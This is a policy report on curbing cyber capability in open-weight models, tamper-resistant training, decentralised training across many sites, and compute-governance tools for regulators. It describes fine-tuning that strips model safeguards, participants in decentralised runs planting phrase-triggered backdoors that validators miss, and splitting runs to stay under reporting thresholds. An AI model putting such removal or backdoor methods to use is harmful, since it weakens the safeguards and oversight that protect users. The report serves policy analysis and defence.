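Removing the data doubled the new model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, so the filtered model still solved 81% of the tasks. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Filtering therefore reversed about a sixth of the new model's 57-point gain over Kimi K3, and anyone who replaces Kimi K3 with the filtered model gets a much more capable hacking tool.

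General coding ability may explain most of what remained. Another possible reason is that Moonshot filtered late, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start of training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the model presumably kept what Kimi K3 had already learned about security. The difference between 90.5% and 81% also doesn't show how long the reduction would last if someone trained the released model on the filtered-out material.

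Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid open releases that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). The company said the model was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open weights let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Moonshot may also have been responding to the Chinese government, which a week earlier had proposed banning exports of technology that uses AI to generate malware.

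Under Moonshot's rule, the acceptable level of hacking ability in an open model rises whenever closed models improve. That level is already high. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the filtered Kimi model did about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security measures, although neither model completed AISI's hardest network. Mythos 5 is one of the two models that the US Commerce Department restricted in June. Less than five months after Mythos 5 was released, anyone could download a model that did about as well on those three networks.

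### Making weights resist change

Other methods are applied after the model has learned something dangerous. "Unlearning" is meant to erase the knowledge, and tamper-resistant training is meant to keep a safeguard working if someone later modifies the model. One way to do the latter is to simulate attacks during training and adjust the weights until the safeguard withstands them.

The results so far are poor. Researchers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but when other teams attacked such defences, the best lasted only several hundred training steps, according to a review by Casper and colleagues. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make this difficult. They also leave open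 the possibility that some kinds of knowledge cannot be thoroughly removed once a model has been trained.

The review lists 16 unsolved problems, and those about testing may matter most to a government. A safety agency cannot set a pass mark for tamper resistance without an agreed way to measure it. Test results currently change with small details of the attack, and researchers have mostly studied fine-tuning, although users can modify a model in many other ways. A safeguard may look strong in its inventors' tests only because they did not try an attack that would defeat it.

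Developers also publish very little about this. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded language models of 2025, each from a different organisation. Six mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, some in only a sentence or two. Only the gpt-oss report covered tests of what the model could do after hostile modification. None mentioned tamper-resistant training or staged release. Some companies may have done more than they reported, but outsiders could not tell.

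A developer's claims about what it filtered out of its training data are hard to check. In principle, a company could use cryptography to prove that it excluded certain material without revealing the data it used, but for models with billions of parameters this currently takes far too much computation. A government that wanted to know what Moonshot removed would have to inspect the data or rely on tests of the finished model.

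### Releasing in stages

Staged release needs no new science, and Chinese developers already use a simple form of it. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 as a hosted model in August 2026 and held back the weights for about two weeks while vetted security partners tested it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, attributes the delay to the model's ability to exploit software flaws, which grew more than Z.ai intended after the company rewarded the model for finding them. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on the Chrome test that CAISI had used, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2.

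OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in response that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security work, and they can keep that requirement indefinitely, whereas Z.ai's condition ended when it published the weights. The experiment that produced one-click attacks on Firefox followed in October. Two weeks of testing can reveal a problem, but testing helps only if the developer is willing to change or withhold the model in response.

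Developers can prolong the intermediate stage by technical means, such as keeping part of the model on their own server or tying the model to particular hardware. Casper and colleagues are cautious about all of these methods. If part of the model stays on the server, users may be able to reconstruct it, and the constant exchange of data slows the model down. Encryption that would let people run a model without reading its weights works in practice only for models with tens of millions of parameters, whereas Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion.

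*Beyond the binary*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), proposes more broadly that openness should depend on assessed risk and that developers should have to show a release is safe enough. Government safety institutes would work with specialists in fields such as biosecurity to define threats, tests and thresholds. Developers could still publish most models freely. If a model exceeded a threshold but had clear scientific value, only verified researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank restricts access to sensitive medical records. Others could experiment with it in a controlled environment without receiving the weights. CFG accepts that some future models might be too dangerous for any of these forms of access.

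A single researcher in the restricted tier could make the weights public permanently by leaking them. Medical databases can be leaked too, but a leaked model could also carry out cyberattacks. Keeping the weights on a server where researchers can work with them would be safer, but it would rule out some of the private and independent research that makes open weights useful.

CFG's tiers would also need legal force or some reward for developers who respect them. Licence terms alone are weak. CFG gives the example of Meta, whose models were allegedly used for military purposes even though its licence prohibited it.

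### If rivals release anyway

If a country holds its own developers back, a foreign company may publish an equally capable model. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel of CFG favour tiers, but their paper *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes a case that fits this objection. In July 2025 OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for extra safety tests. It trained the model to perform malicious tasks, concluded that the result was no more dangerous than existing models, and published the gpt-oss weights. Within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. The three researchers cite this as a reason for a common standard, though a developer could equally conclude that the tests are not worth running.

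The availability of another Chinese model similarly limited the benefit of Moonshot's filter. On Moonshot's own test, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, above the filtered Kimi model and below the unfiltered one. Filtering kept Kimi from setting a new record for open models, but an attacker could use DeepSeek's higher-scoring model instead.

The usual reply is that even a temporary delay is valuable, because it lengthens what AISI calls the "advance notice" that defenders get from the gap between closed and open models. The argument works well for flaws that a company can fix within weeks, if users install the fix. It works less well for old equipment that nobody updates, and probably for biology, where defences such as screening orders for synthetic DNA depend on many suppliers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes AISI, which warns against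 complacency and calls the risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible".

The further a developer leads other open developers, the longer it can delay the spread of new abilities by withholding a model. In August, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 tied on a general index of ability, so withholding either would have made little difference to what most people could do. But GLM-5.3 scored far higher on the Chrome test, so withholding it would have kept that extra skill from being openly available until another open model caught up.

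The objection also relies on foreign developers publishing whatever they have. Z.ai and Moonshot are among the strongest of those rivals, and within three months one delayed releasing its weights to allow testing and the other gave up some performance to reduce misuse. Neither kept a model closed, but both took these steps without a common standard requiring them.

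## How is one model trained across many separate sites, and how far has this got?

Moonshot could remove security exercises from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training because it ran all the training itself. A decentralised run has no single owner. The largest known decentralised run, Covenant-72B, produced a model roughly as good as one Meta trained in its own data centres in 2023.

The methods behind decentralised training can also help a single company that cannot get enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though Epoch AI expects developers to build larger single sites first.

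### Why training usually happens in one building

In ordinary training, engineers put a copy of the model on each of many groups of GPUs and give each group different text. Each group calculates a gradient, a list showing how to change every weight to reduce the error on that text. The groups then average their gradients and all make the same small change to their weights, which completes one training step. Training DeepSeek's V3 model, which has 671 billion parameters, took about 235,000 steps.

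Every copy of the model must be identical before the next training step begins, so the chips exchange updates several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains. A model too big for one chip creates more traffic, because the chips that share it must keep passing intermediate results to each other.

Data centres have special cabling to move data between chips. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, put the speed at hundreds of gigabytes per second between chips in one server and tens of gigabytes per second between servers. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits (less than a hundredth of a gigabyte) per second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a model the size of DeepSeek V3 would need eight days to exchange a single update at that speed, and about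 5,000 years to finish training.

Ordinary training also stalls when a machine drops out, because no step can finish until every chip has done its part. Meta's Llama 3 405B run used 16,384 GPUs and was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. Meta owned the cluster, so it could replace a faulty chip and restart from a saved copy. A network of volunteers who leave without notice would spend much of its time restarting.

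### Training apart, then averaging

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, found a way for sites to work alone for long stretches. Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, repeats the following round:

1. Every site starts with the same weights, *θ*.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own share of the text for *H* steps without contacting the others. *H* is therefore the number of training steps between two exchanges.
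3. Site *i* ends up with slightly different weights, *θᵢ*, and sends out the net change, *θ* − *θᵢ*.
4. The changes from all *k* sites are averaged: Δ = (1/*k*) × [(*θ* − *θ*₁) + … + (*θ* − *θₖ*)].
5. Every site updates the old weights to *θ* − *α*Δ, where *α* sets the size of the update, and the next round begins.

Suppose one weight starts at 0.50 and three sites move it to 0.44, 0.47 and 0.47. The net changes are 0.06, 0.03 and 0.03, which average 0.04. If *α* is 1, all three sites start the next round with 0.46. In DiLoCo, the last step also adds momentum, which carries some of the change from earlier rounds into the current one.

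With eight sites and an *H* of 500, the sites communicated 500 times less often than in ordinary training. The model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 15.02, slightly better than the 15.30 from ordinary training with the same amount of computation and text. A larger *H* reduces traffic further but lets the copies drift further apart before the sites average them. In these tests, perplexity was only 2.9% higher with an *H* of 1,000 than with an *H* of 50. But the models had only 60 to 400 million parameters, so the tests did not show whether the method would work on a large one.

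The startup Prime Intellect then used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 14 sites that it had approved in advance. With *H* set to 100, the sites trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent about eight minutes exchanging updates, with their chips mostly idle. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) describes a method that reduces this idle time by exchanging one portion of the weights at a time while training continues. According to Epoch AI, this method combined with smaller updates needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary training.

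### Making each update smaller

Engineers shrink updates in two main ways. Quantisation stores each number less precisely, for example in 8 bits instead of the usual 32. Sparsification leaves most of the numbers out and sends only the largest.

Covenant-72B used SparseLoCo, a 2025 method that combines both with DiLoCo's rounds. It divides an update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest from each. Each number sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position in the block. This shrinks a block from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of about 146. Each site records what it left out and adds most of it to its next update, so a small change that keeps recurring is eventually sent.

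Covenant-72B has about 72.7 billion parameters. At 4 bytes each, a full update would be roughly 291 gigabytes and would take about six and a half hours to send over a 100-megabit line. Compression reduces the update to about 2 gigabytes, which takes less than three minutes to send. *H* was 30, so each site sent one compressed update every 30 steps. Together, compressing updates and sending them less often cut the data each site sent by a factor of more than 4,000, compared with sending a full update after every step.

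### What Covenant-72B achieved

The startup Covenant AI ran the training on a Bittensor subnet. *Covenant-72B* counts at least 70 participants over the whole run. In an average round, about 24 submitted updates and 17 had theirs accepted, with a maximum of 20. Although the training was permissionless, each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, which ruled out people with only gaming computers.

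The chips spent about 94% of the time computing, compared with 82% for INTELLECT-1, even though the new model was seven times larger. Covenant AI trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens and compared it with two earlier models trained over the internet and two of similar size trained in data centres. One of the data-centre models was K2, from the open research project LLM360, which is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2.

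| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Where it was trained | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | Internet, open to anyone | 67.1% | 56.8% | 80.6% |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Internet, approved sites | 32.7% | 44.8% | 70.3% |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Internet, approved sites | 24.2% | 31.1% | 63.7% |
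| LLM360 K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | Data centre | 65.5% | 53.8% | 82.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | Data centre | 65.6% | 57.4% | 84.3% |

MMLU tests knowledge across many academic subjects, ARC-Challenge tests school science, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a short text. Covenant-72B scored far better than the earlier internet-trained models and about as well as the two trained in data centres.

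Its lead on MMLU probably comes more from the choice of text than from the training method. It scored only 62.5%, below both data-centre models, until a final phase that used about 1% of the tokens and switched from ordinary web text to a selected mixture that included instructions, code and mathematics. The chat version, which Covenant AI fine-tuned separately, scored higher than K2's chat version on a set of competition mathematics problems (26.3% to 19.1%) but lower on simpler word problems (63.9% to 79.0%).

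A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, which gives about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP for Covenant-72B, 5.5 × 10^23 for K2 and 8.4 × 10^23 for Llama 2 70B. Training over the internet therefore had no obvious penalty at this size, although a small one can't be measured because the models were trained on different text.

Current leading models use far more computation than decentralised runs. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in early December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP each, many of them far less (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) says this figure includes training after the main run. A reply there points out that the largest models may have used more, since McCandlish said only "most". Covenant-72B used about a two-hundredth of 10^26 FLOP.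 In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs used about a thousandth as much computation as leading models such as xAI's Grok 4.

The gap in computation must therefore be less than 200-fold for many Claude models. The gap in ability is much wider than that might suggest, since Covenant-72B's closest match is a model from 2023. Anthropic evidently gets much more out of each operation, so a network would need better data and methods as well as more chips to catch up.

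No larger decentralised run seems to have followed by early December 2026. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a bigger run that is open in the sense that anyone can watch it live, but one foundation donated the computing power, rather than independent participants pooling theirs. The run uses 18 trillion tokens, and the model uses only 23 billion of its parameters for any one token, so the same rule gives about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times Covenant-72B's total.

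### Splitting the model between small machines

In DiLoCo and SparseLoCo, every site has to hold a complete copy of the model. Covenant-72B's weights alone take up 291 gigabytes at 4 bytes each, and the training software keeps at least two more numbers for every weight. A consumer graphics card has a few tens of gigabytes of memory at most, so each participant needed eight data-centre chips.

Agora, also from Pluralis Research, avoids the problem by giving each machine only one slice of the model, as the company's unextractable models do. Avraham and colleagues used it in 2026 to train Pluralis-8B, with 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens. Outside contributors supplied 330 nodes over 40 days, most with consumer GPUs. Agora divided the model into seven stages and put copies of each stage on many machines. Coordinating programs sent every batch of text through one machine per stage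 and sent the error signals back the same way. Agora compressed this traffic about a hundredfold. Machines that held the same stage averaged a small part of their weights from time to time.

The method also handles uneven machines better. Agora sends more work to fast machines and skips those that have failed, so training continued through 669 arrivals and 607 departures. In tests on a model with about 1 billion parameters, training tolerated differences between machines of up to ten to one. It worsened only when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in averaging.

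Pluralis-8B's final prediction error was close to that of a comparable model trained in one place. Per unit of computing power, the network did 63% as much training as a cluster of Nvidia H100 chips would have. That is a good result for home internet connections, but the run used only about a twentieth of Covenant-72B's computation.

A single program, the Authorizer, admitted every machine to the run and assigned it a stage, although Pluralis calls the run permissionless. A regulator could regard the Authorizer as a control point.

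BlockTrain, from the company Spheroid Labs, tries to make the machines less dependent on one another. In Agora, a machine cannot update its slice of the model until error signals come back from later stages. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) instead gives each slice its own task. Every slice learns to predict the same text, but from a copy with a different amount of random noise added, so a machine can train its slice without waiting for the others.

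BlockTrain's best result had a prediction error of 1.359, close to the roughly 1.32 from ordinary training. That model had only about 40 million parameters, 1,800 times fewer than Covenant-72B, and it trained on a single GPU. A short run across three machines on the public internet had an error of 1.811. The paper also mentions 75.8 billion parameters, but this comes from a speed test with random weights, and nobody has trained a BlockTrain model of that size.

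*Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) describes a way to train on long documents by splitting them between machines. With compression, an 800-million-parameter model trained almost as fast over 300-megabit lines as over a 100-gigabit network. Without it, training was more than 20 times slower. This method is also promising, but the test was small.

Decentralised networks may be better at improving an existing model than at training one from scratch. In reinforcement learning, machines spend much of their time generating attempted answers, which the training software then scores. They can do this with slightly outdated weights, so slow connections matter less. Prime Intellect used more than 800 nodes this way to train INTELLECT-2 from QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Later tests suggested that INTELLECT-2 was worse than QwQ-32B, although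 Kryś and colleagues say it is unclear whether decentralisation was the cause. Prime Intellect trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, centrally. Still, a network that starts from downloaded weights can skip the most expensive part of training, so each stronger open-weight release gives it a better starting point.

### Checking the work of strangers

A company that trains a model on its own chips can assume they run the code it gives them, but a permissionless network pays strangers to do the training, and they may submit random numbers, copy someone else's update or try to damage the model.

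Covenant-72B used a system called Gauntlet to check participants' work. Its validator ran quick checks on every participant, such as whether their copy matched the current model. For a sample of participants, it also measured how much each one's update reduced the model's prediction error on small amounts of text, both text assigned to that participant and other text. If the update helped more with the other text, the participant had probably not done the assigned work and received a negative score. The validator kept a running ranking because a single test could be misleading. The software also scaled the updates by their typical size so that no single participant could dominate the average.

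These checks are good at catching participants who skimp on the work. Deliberate sabotage seems harder to detect, because an update could improve predictions on ordinary text and still teach the model to misbehave when a rare phrase appears in its input. *Covenant-72B* reports no test of such an attack.

Agora's Authorizer instead checks the software package a participant runs before letting their machine join. That may deter casual cheating, but the participant still owns the hardware and has more opportunity to tamper with it than an employee in a guarded data centre.

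### Why a bigger network is not simply a better one

Additional sites contribute less and less to what the model learns. In DiLoCo's experiments, training eight copies of the model instead of one lowered perplexity from 16.23 to 15.02. Training 64 copies took eight times as much computation as training eight, and lowered perplexity only to 14.96.

Epoch AI draws a similar conclusion from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), a study of how DiLoCo behaves as models grow. Splitting a run between eight sites had about the same effect as dividing its computation by 1.5. If each further eightfold increase in sites had the same effect, a network of 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as a data centre to train an equally good model. This extrapolates far beyond any experiment, but it suggests why Covenant AI's approach of using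 a few powerful sites worked well. The drawback is that such a network increasingly resembles a group of data centres.

The other limit is how much of the world's computing power a network can attract. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the world had AI chips equivalent to 15.7 million H100s, and that the largest data centres each held less than 2% of them. A network as powerful as Folding@home at its peak could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days if its machines were suited to AI training. A network with hardware worth about $30 billion, as much as Bitcoin's, could support a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. But leading AI companies have little reason to lend their chips to such a network, because they can train more efficiently in their own data centres.

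Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while leading centralised runs had recently grown about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubted they would continue, and did not expect decentralised training to catch up this decade.

So far, the doubt looks justified, because the known decentralised runs have fallen well behind the trend of 20-fold growth. At that rate, the largest run would reach roughly 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of that, no more than the largest runs Epoch AI had counted a year earlier. A larger run may be under way without a public announcement.

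## Can a regulator detect or stop training spread over many sites?

Compute governance means regulating AI through the hardware that trains and runs it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains why this looks easier than regulating data or algorithms. Large training runs need so much equipment and electricity that outsiders can detect them. Regulators can measure the computation a run uses, which roughly tracks what the model can do. Governments can also deny chips to particular buyers, and they need to deal with only a few manufacturers. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make chips with features smaller than 14 nanometres, and the leading producers were TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

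### What changes when a run is spread out

A company that trains one model across a dozen data centres still needs a dozen large buildings, each using a lot of power. In Epoch AI's outline of a 10-gigawatt run, each site would draw more than 800 megawatts, which would be hard to hide from the local electricity company. A regulator would find it harder to tell that the sites were working on the same model. But the company needs at least as many chips as it would in one place, so chipmakers' sales records and export controls are still useful. Once a regulator suspects that the sites are linked, it can question the company, and a court can order the company to stop work at all of them.

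Decentralised training is harder to detect from outside. Most of the machines that trained Pluralis-8B had consumer graphics cards, and a machine like that in a spare room looks like any other. No single buyer bought all the chips, so there was no large sale for a government to block.

A permissionless network has to advertise its training runs so that strangers can join, and if it pays them, its software must also record what they contributed. A regulator could therefore learn about Covenant-72B from public announcements, whereas a company training in secret across several data centres would announce nothing. A closed group of owners could also keep its work quiet, but it would give up the openness that lets a network grow. The regulator would have more difficulty stopping a permissionless network than finding it.

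Both kinds of training use chips from the same small industry, whether they are gaming cards or data-centre chips. A government can take advantage of this mainly before the chips are sold, and has much less influence over the millions of cards already in people's computers.

### What the legal thresholds count

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP and includes later fine-tuning in the total. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

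Both laws count the total computation wherever it happens, so a company cannot avoid them just by spreading training over more sites. But they rely on someone knowing the total and reporting it, and Ansari notes that regulators have no independent technical way to check it. In a distributed run, one company has the records. In a decentralised run, the total may be public, but nobody may accept the legal role of developer. A network of independent owners is also unlikely to have $500 million in revenue.

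Other rules have depended directly on location. President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports on very fast computing clusters, which it defined as machines in a single data centre linked by high-speed connections. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Current decentralised runs are far below the thresholds, since even Covenant-72B used only about a twentieth of the compute set by the European one. McCandlish's disclosure suggests that the Californian threshold also misses most of the Claude models released in 2026.

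Dean Ball foresaw part of this problem in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written after California's governor vetoed the earlier bill SB 1047. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold applies to more small companies. If lawmakers raise the threshold to exempt those companies, it misses newer models that do more with less computation. Ball's example was that models with 8 billion parameters matched GPT-4 on some important tests within 18 months.

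### Three problems for regulators

Kryś and colleagues are most concerned about what they call "compute structuring", which means dividing a training run into pieces that each stay below a reporting limit. This matters most for rules that apply to one cloud company or one site at a time, because no single supplier sees the whole run. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, likewise concludes that current thresholds alone would not reliably catch distributed training.

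They also expect decentralised training to spread advanced abilities more widely. Decentralised training could matter more if companies such as Moonshot stopped publishing weights, because it would offer another route to a model that no company controlled. A true peer-to-peer network might also have no obvious operator whom a state could order to shut it down.

Kryś and colleagues do not conclude that chips matter less, because large companies can adopt any improvement the networks invent and have far more hardware to use it on. They suggest judging decentralised AI by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what already exists. If networks stay well behind and defences improve, governments may not need to intervene.

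By that standard, decentralised training adds little risk today, because anyone can download models much stronger than Covenant-72B. That would change if a network substantially improved a downloaded model, which INTELLECT-2 apparently failed to do.

### Tools for enforcement

Regulators can supplement a threshold in several ways. The readiness ratings for the first five in the table follow Ansari's, where "near-term" means that the tool needs engineering work but no fundamental research.

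| Tool | Readiness | Cost in privacy or independence | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Near-term | Officials learn who owns each chip | Chipmakers, dealers and later owners |
| Location verification | Near-term in software; stronger hardware versions need research | Officials learn roughly where each chip is | Chip designers, owners and whoever runs the servers |
| Time-limited chip licences | Need research and development | The issuer can disable someone else's property | Chip designers and the governments of importing countries |
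| Cloud customer checks | Near-term | Suppliers collect identities, ownership details and stated purposes | Cloud companies in many countries |
| Inspections | Ready now | Inspectors may see trade secrets or enter homes | Site owners and local authorities |
| Whistleblower rewards | Ready where the law provides for them | Informants reveal confidential business records | Employees, and courts that protect them |

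### Knowing where the chips are

A chip registry gives every advanced chip an identity number and records each owner from the factory until the chip is destroyed. Nuclear inspectors keep similar accounts of uranium. New chips are fairly easy to register because few factories make them, but chips already in use are harder because their owners would have to come forward. A registry would show a regulator that a company had bought 50,000 chips for five sites, but not whether all five were training one model.

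Location verification checks whether a chip is at its registered location. A server at a known place sends the chip a random message, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals cannot travel faster than light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Measurements from several servers narrow the area. Network delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is.

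Ansari cites an estimate that a software version would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is more cautious. It describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial" and recommends following up suspicious results from these timed checks with physical inspections. CSET expects such a system to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warns of serious shortcomings that have had too little attention. It suggests that a certified third party run the servers and that a single body track where every chip belongs, even after several resales.

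The American Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for exported chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, recalls Nvidia's representatives saying privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about it. The company already sells a monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, that could indicate which country a customer's chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

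The Chip Security Act lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including "periodic" audits. Rehman (2026), a blogger without legal training, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspectors need to arrive unannounced, as they sometimes do at nuclear sites. That seems right, but the bill's wording would still let Commerce require surprise visits. The version Rehman read gives the department up to a year after passage to impose the first requirements. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill. The Chip Security Act was probably one of them.

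Tracking the location of chips can catch smugglers, but it would do little about a decentralised training run whose participants bought their chips legally, because every chip could be where its owner said it was.

### Switching chips off remotely

A time-limited licence would give a government more power. The chip would work only while it held a valid digital permit, which its owner would have to renew regularly. In one design from the research organisation RAND, a chip whose permit expired would slow to 1% of its normal speed. Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock, so the commercial idea is not new.

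The main technical problem is making the lock hard to remove. One proposal puts up to 10,000 security circuits on each chip, each of which checks the permit and controls an essential part of the chip. Each circuit would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use less than 1% of the transistors in an Nvidia H100. Nobody has built a working version. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. Even if chipmakers began now, they would not reach that point until between 2032 and 2034.

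Such a licence could in principle stop a network that has no operator, because the authority could disable each participating chip. The authority would still have to identify those chips, and disabling one would also stop anything else its owner was using it for, such as medical research or film rendering.

Other countries would have good reason to refuse these chips. If the US government could disable a data centre in Brazil by withholding a permit, Brazil would depend on American goodwill for as long as it used the hardware. Some researchers propose requiring several governments to agree before anyone could disable a chip, but they have not worked out the details. A vote in such a system might give a country more influence over its AI infrastructure than owning the chips would.

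### Customers, sites and insiders

Cloud companies already record which chips a customer uses and for how long, for billing. Customer checks, often called "know your customer" rules after similar rules for banks, would add the customer's identity, owners and purpose. The company could then refuse service or close the account. In January 2026 the United States imposed a version of these checks on organisations in China that import certain advanced chips. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that these organisations must screen their own customers, including those who use the chips remotely.

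One proposal would have cloud companies add up each customer's computing use and warn the authorities as the total approached a threshold, without reading the customer's data or code. This protects privacy fairly well as long as the count stays inside one company. But companies would have to share customer information with one another or with the state to recognise a training run that used several suppliers. They may resist giving rivals such information, and a government database of who trains what would be valuable to spies.

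Cloud companies can also try to recognise AI training by its pattern of power and network use. Software has done this with 95% accuracy in tests across ten kinds of model, but the customers in those tests were not trying to avoid detection. Accuracy also falls when a training run is spread over several suppliers.

Ball objects that if the threshold for a customer check is published, people know exactly what to stay below. A regulator could reduce the problem by checking every customer, but Ball rightly calls that a massive burden. In decentralised networks, customer checks would give a regulator the names of participants who rent machines from a cloud company, but not of those who use a computer at home.

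Inspectors can visit data centres now, without new technology. They could compare the number of chips with the registry and ask to see the owner's records. The work is slow, though, and a visit shows only what is happening that day. It would be disproportionate to search hundreds of homes in different countries because their owners had lent graphics cards to a training run, and most courts would probably want evidence of a serious crime first.

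People inside a company may know much more than an inspector could find out. Rahman lists whistleblowing as a countermeasure, along with chip tracking and forensic accounting (examining financial records for signs of wrongdoing). Rewards could encourage more people to report what they know. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays informants 10% to 30% of what it collects when their information leads to penalties above $1 million. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would create a similar programme for export violations.

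Rewards for tips seem best suited to exposing secret distributed training, because a company would need engineers and accountants at several sites, and any of them could report it. They are less useful against a permissionless network that announces its runs. The rewards also have to be paid from penalties, which a state can collect only from someone it has identified.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

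The United States has recently come to rely more on customer checks. Until November, as section two described, its export authorities did not treat remote use of computing as an export, so Chinese companies could rent American chips abroad that they could not buy. BIS (2026) said that its new rule, which took effect on 19 November, would bring remote access further into line with the limits on shipping chips. The rule also deleted the January 2025 export classification for model weights, so American controls now depend even more on hardware.

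According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier anywhere in the world needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H100s. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on.

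The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the rule narrows the old exemption for cloud computing but does not abolish it. Data centres that already serve customers covered by the rule have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). It also tells data centres and exporters to perform "robust due diligence on their customers" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

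The rule is easy to apply to a company in Malaysia that rents thousands of chips to Moonshot, because the chip supplier can ask about the company, its customer and their contract. Stan adds that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries where the US government sees a high risk of diversion, unless the recipient is an American company.

The rule fits a network of independent owners much less well. A dealer who sells eight chips to a small business usually has no reason to expect that they will be used in a training run for a Chinese company. American export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, but a dealer would need some warning sign to have that awareness. The rule can also cover owners who change how they use their chips after buying them. A large node owner who began serving a Chinese company with hardware above the limit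 might therefore need a licence, but most participants have far too little hardware to reach the limit.

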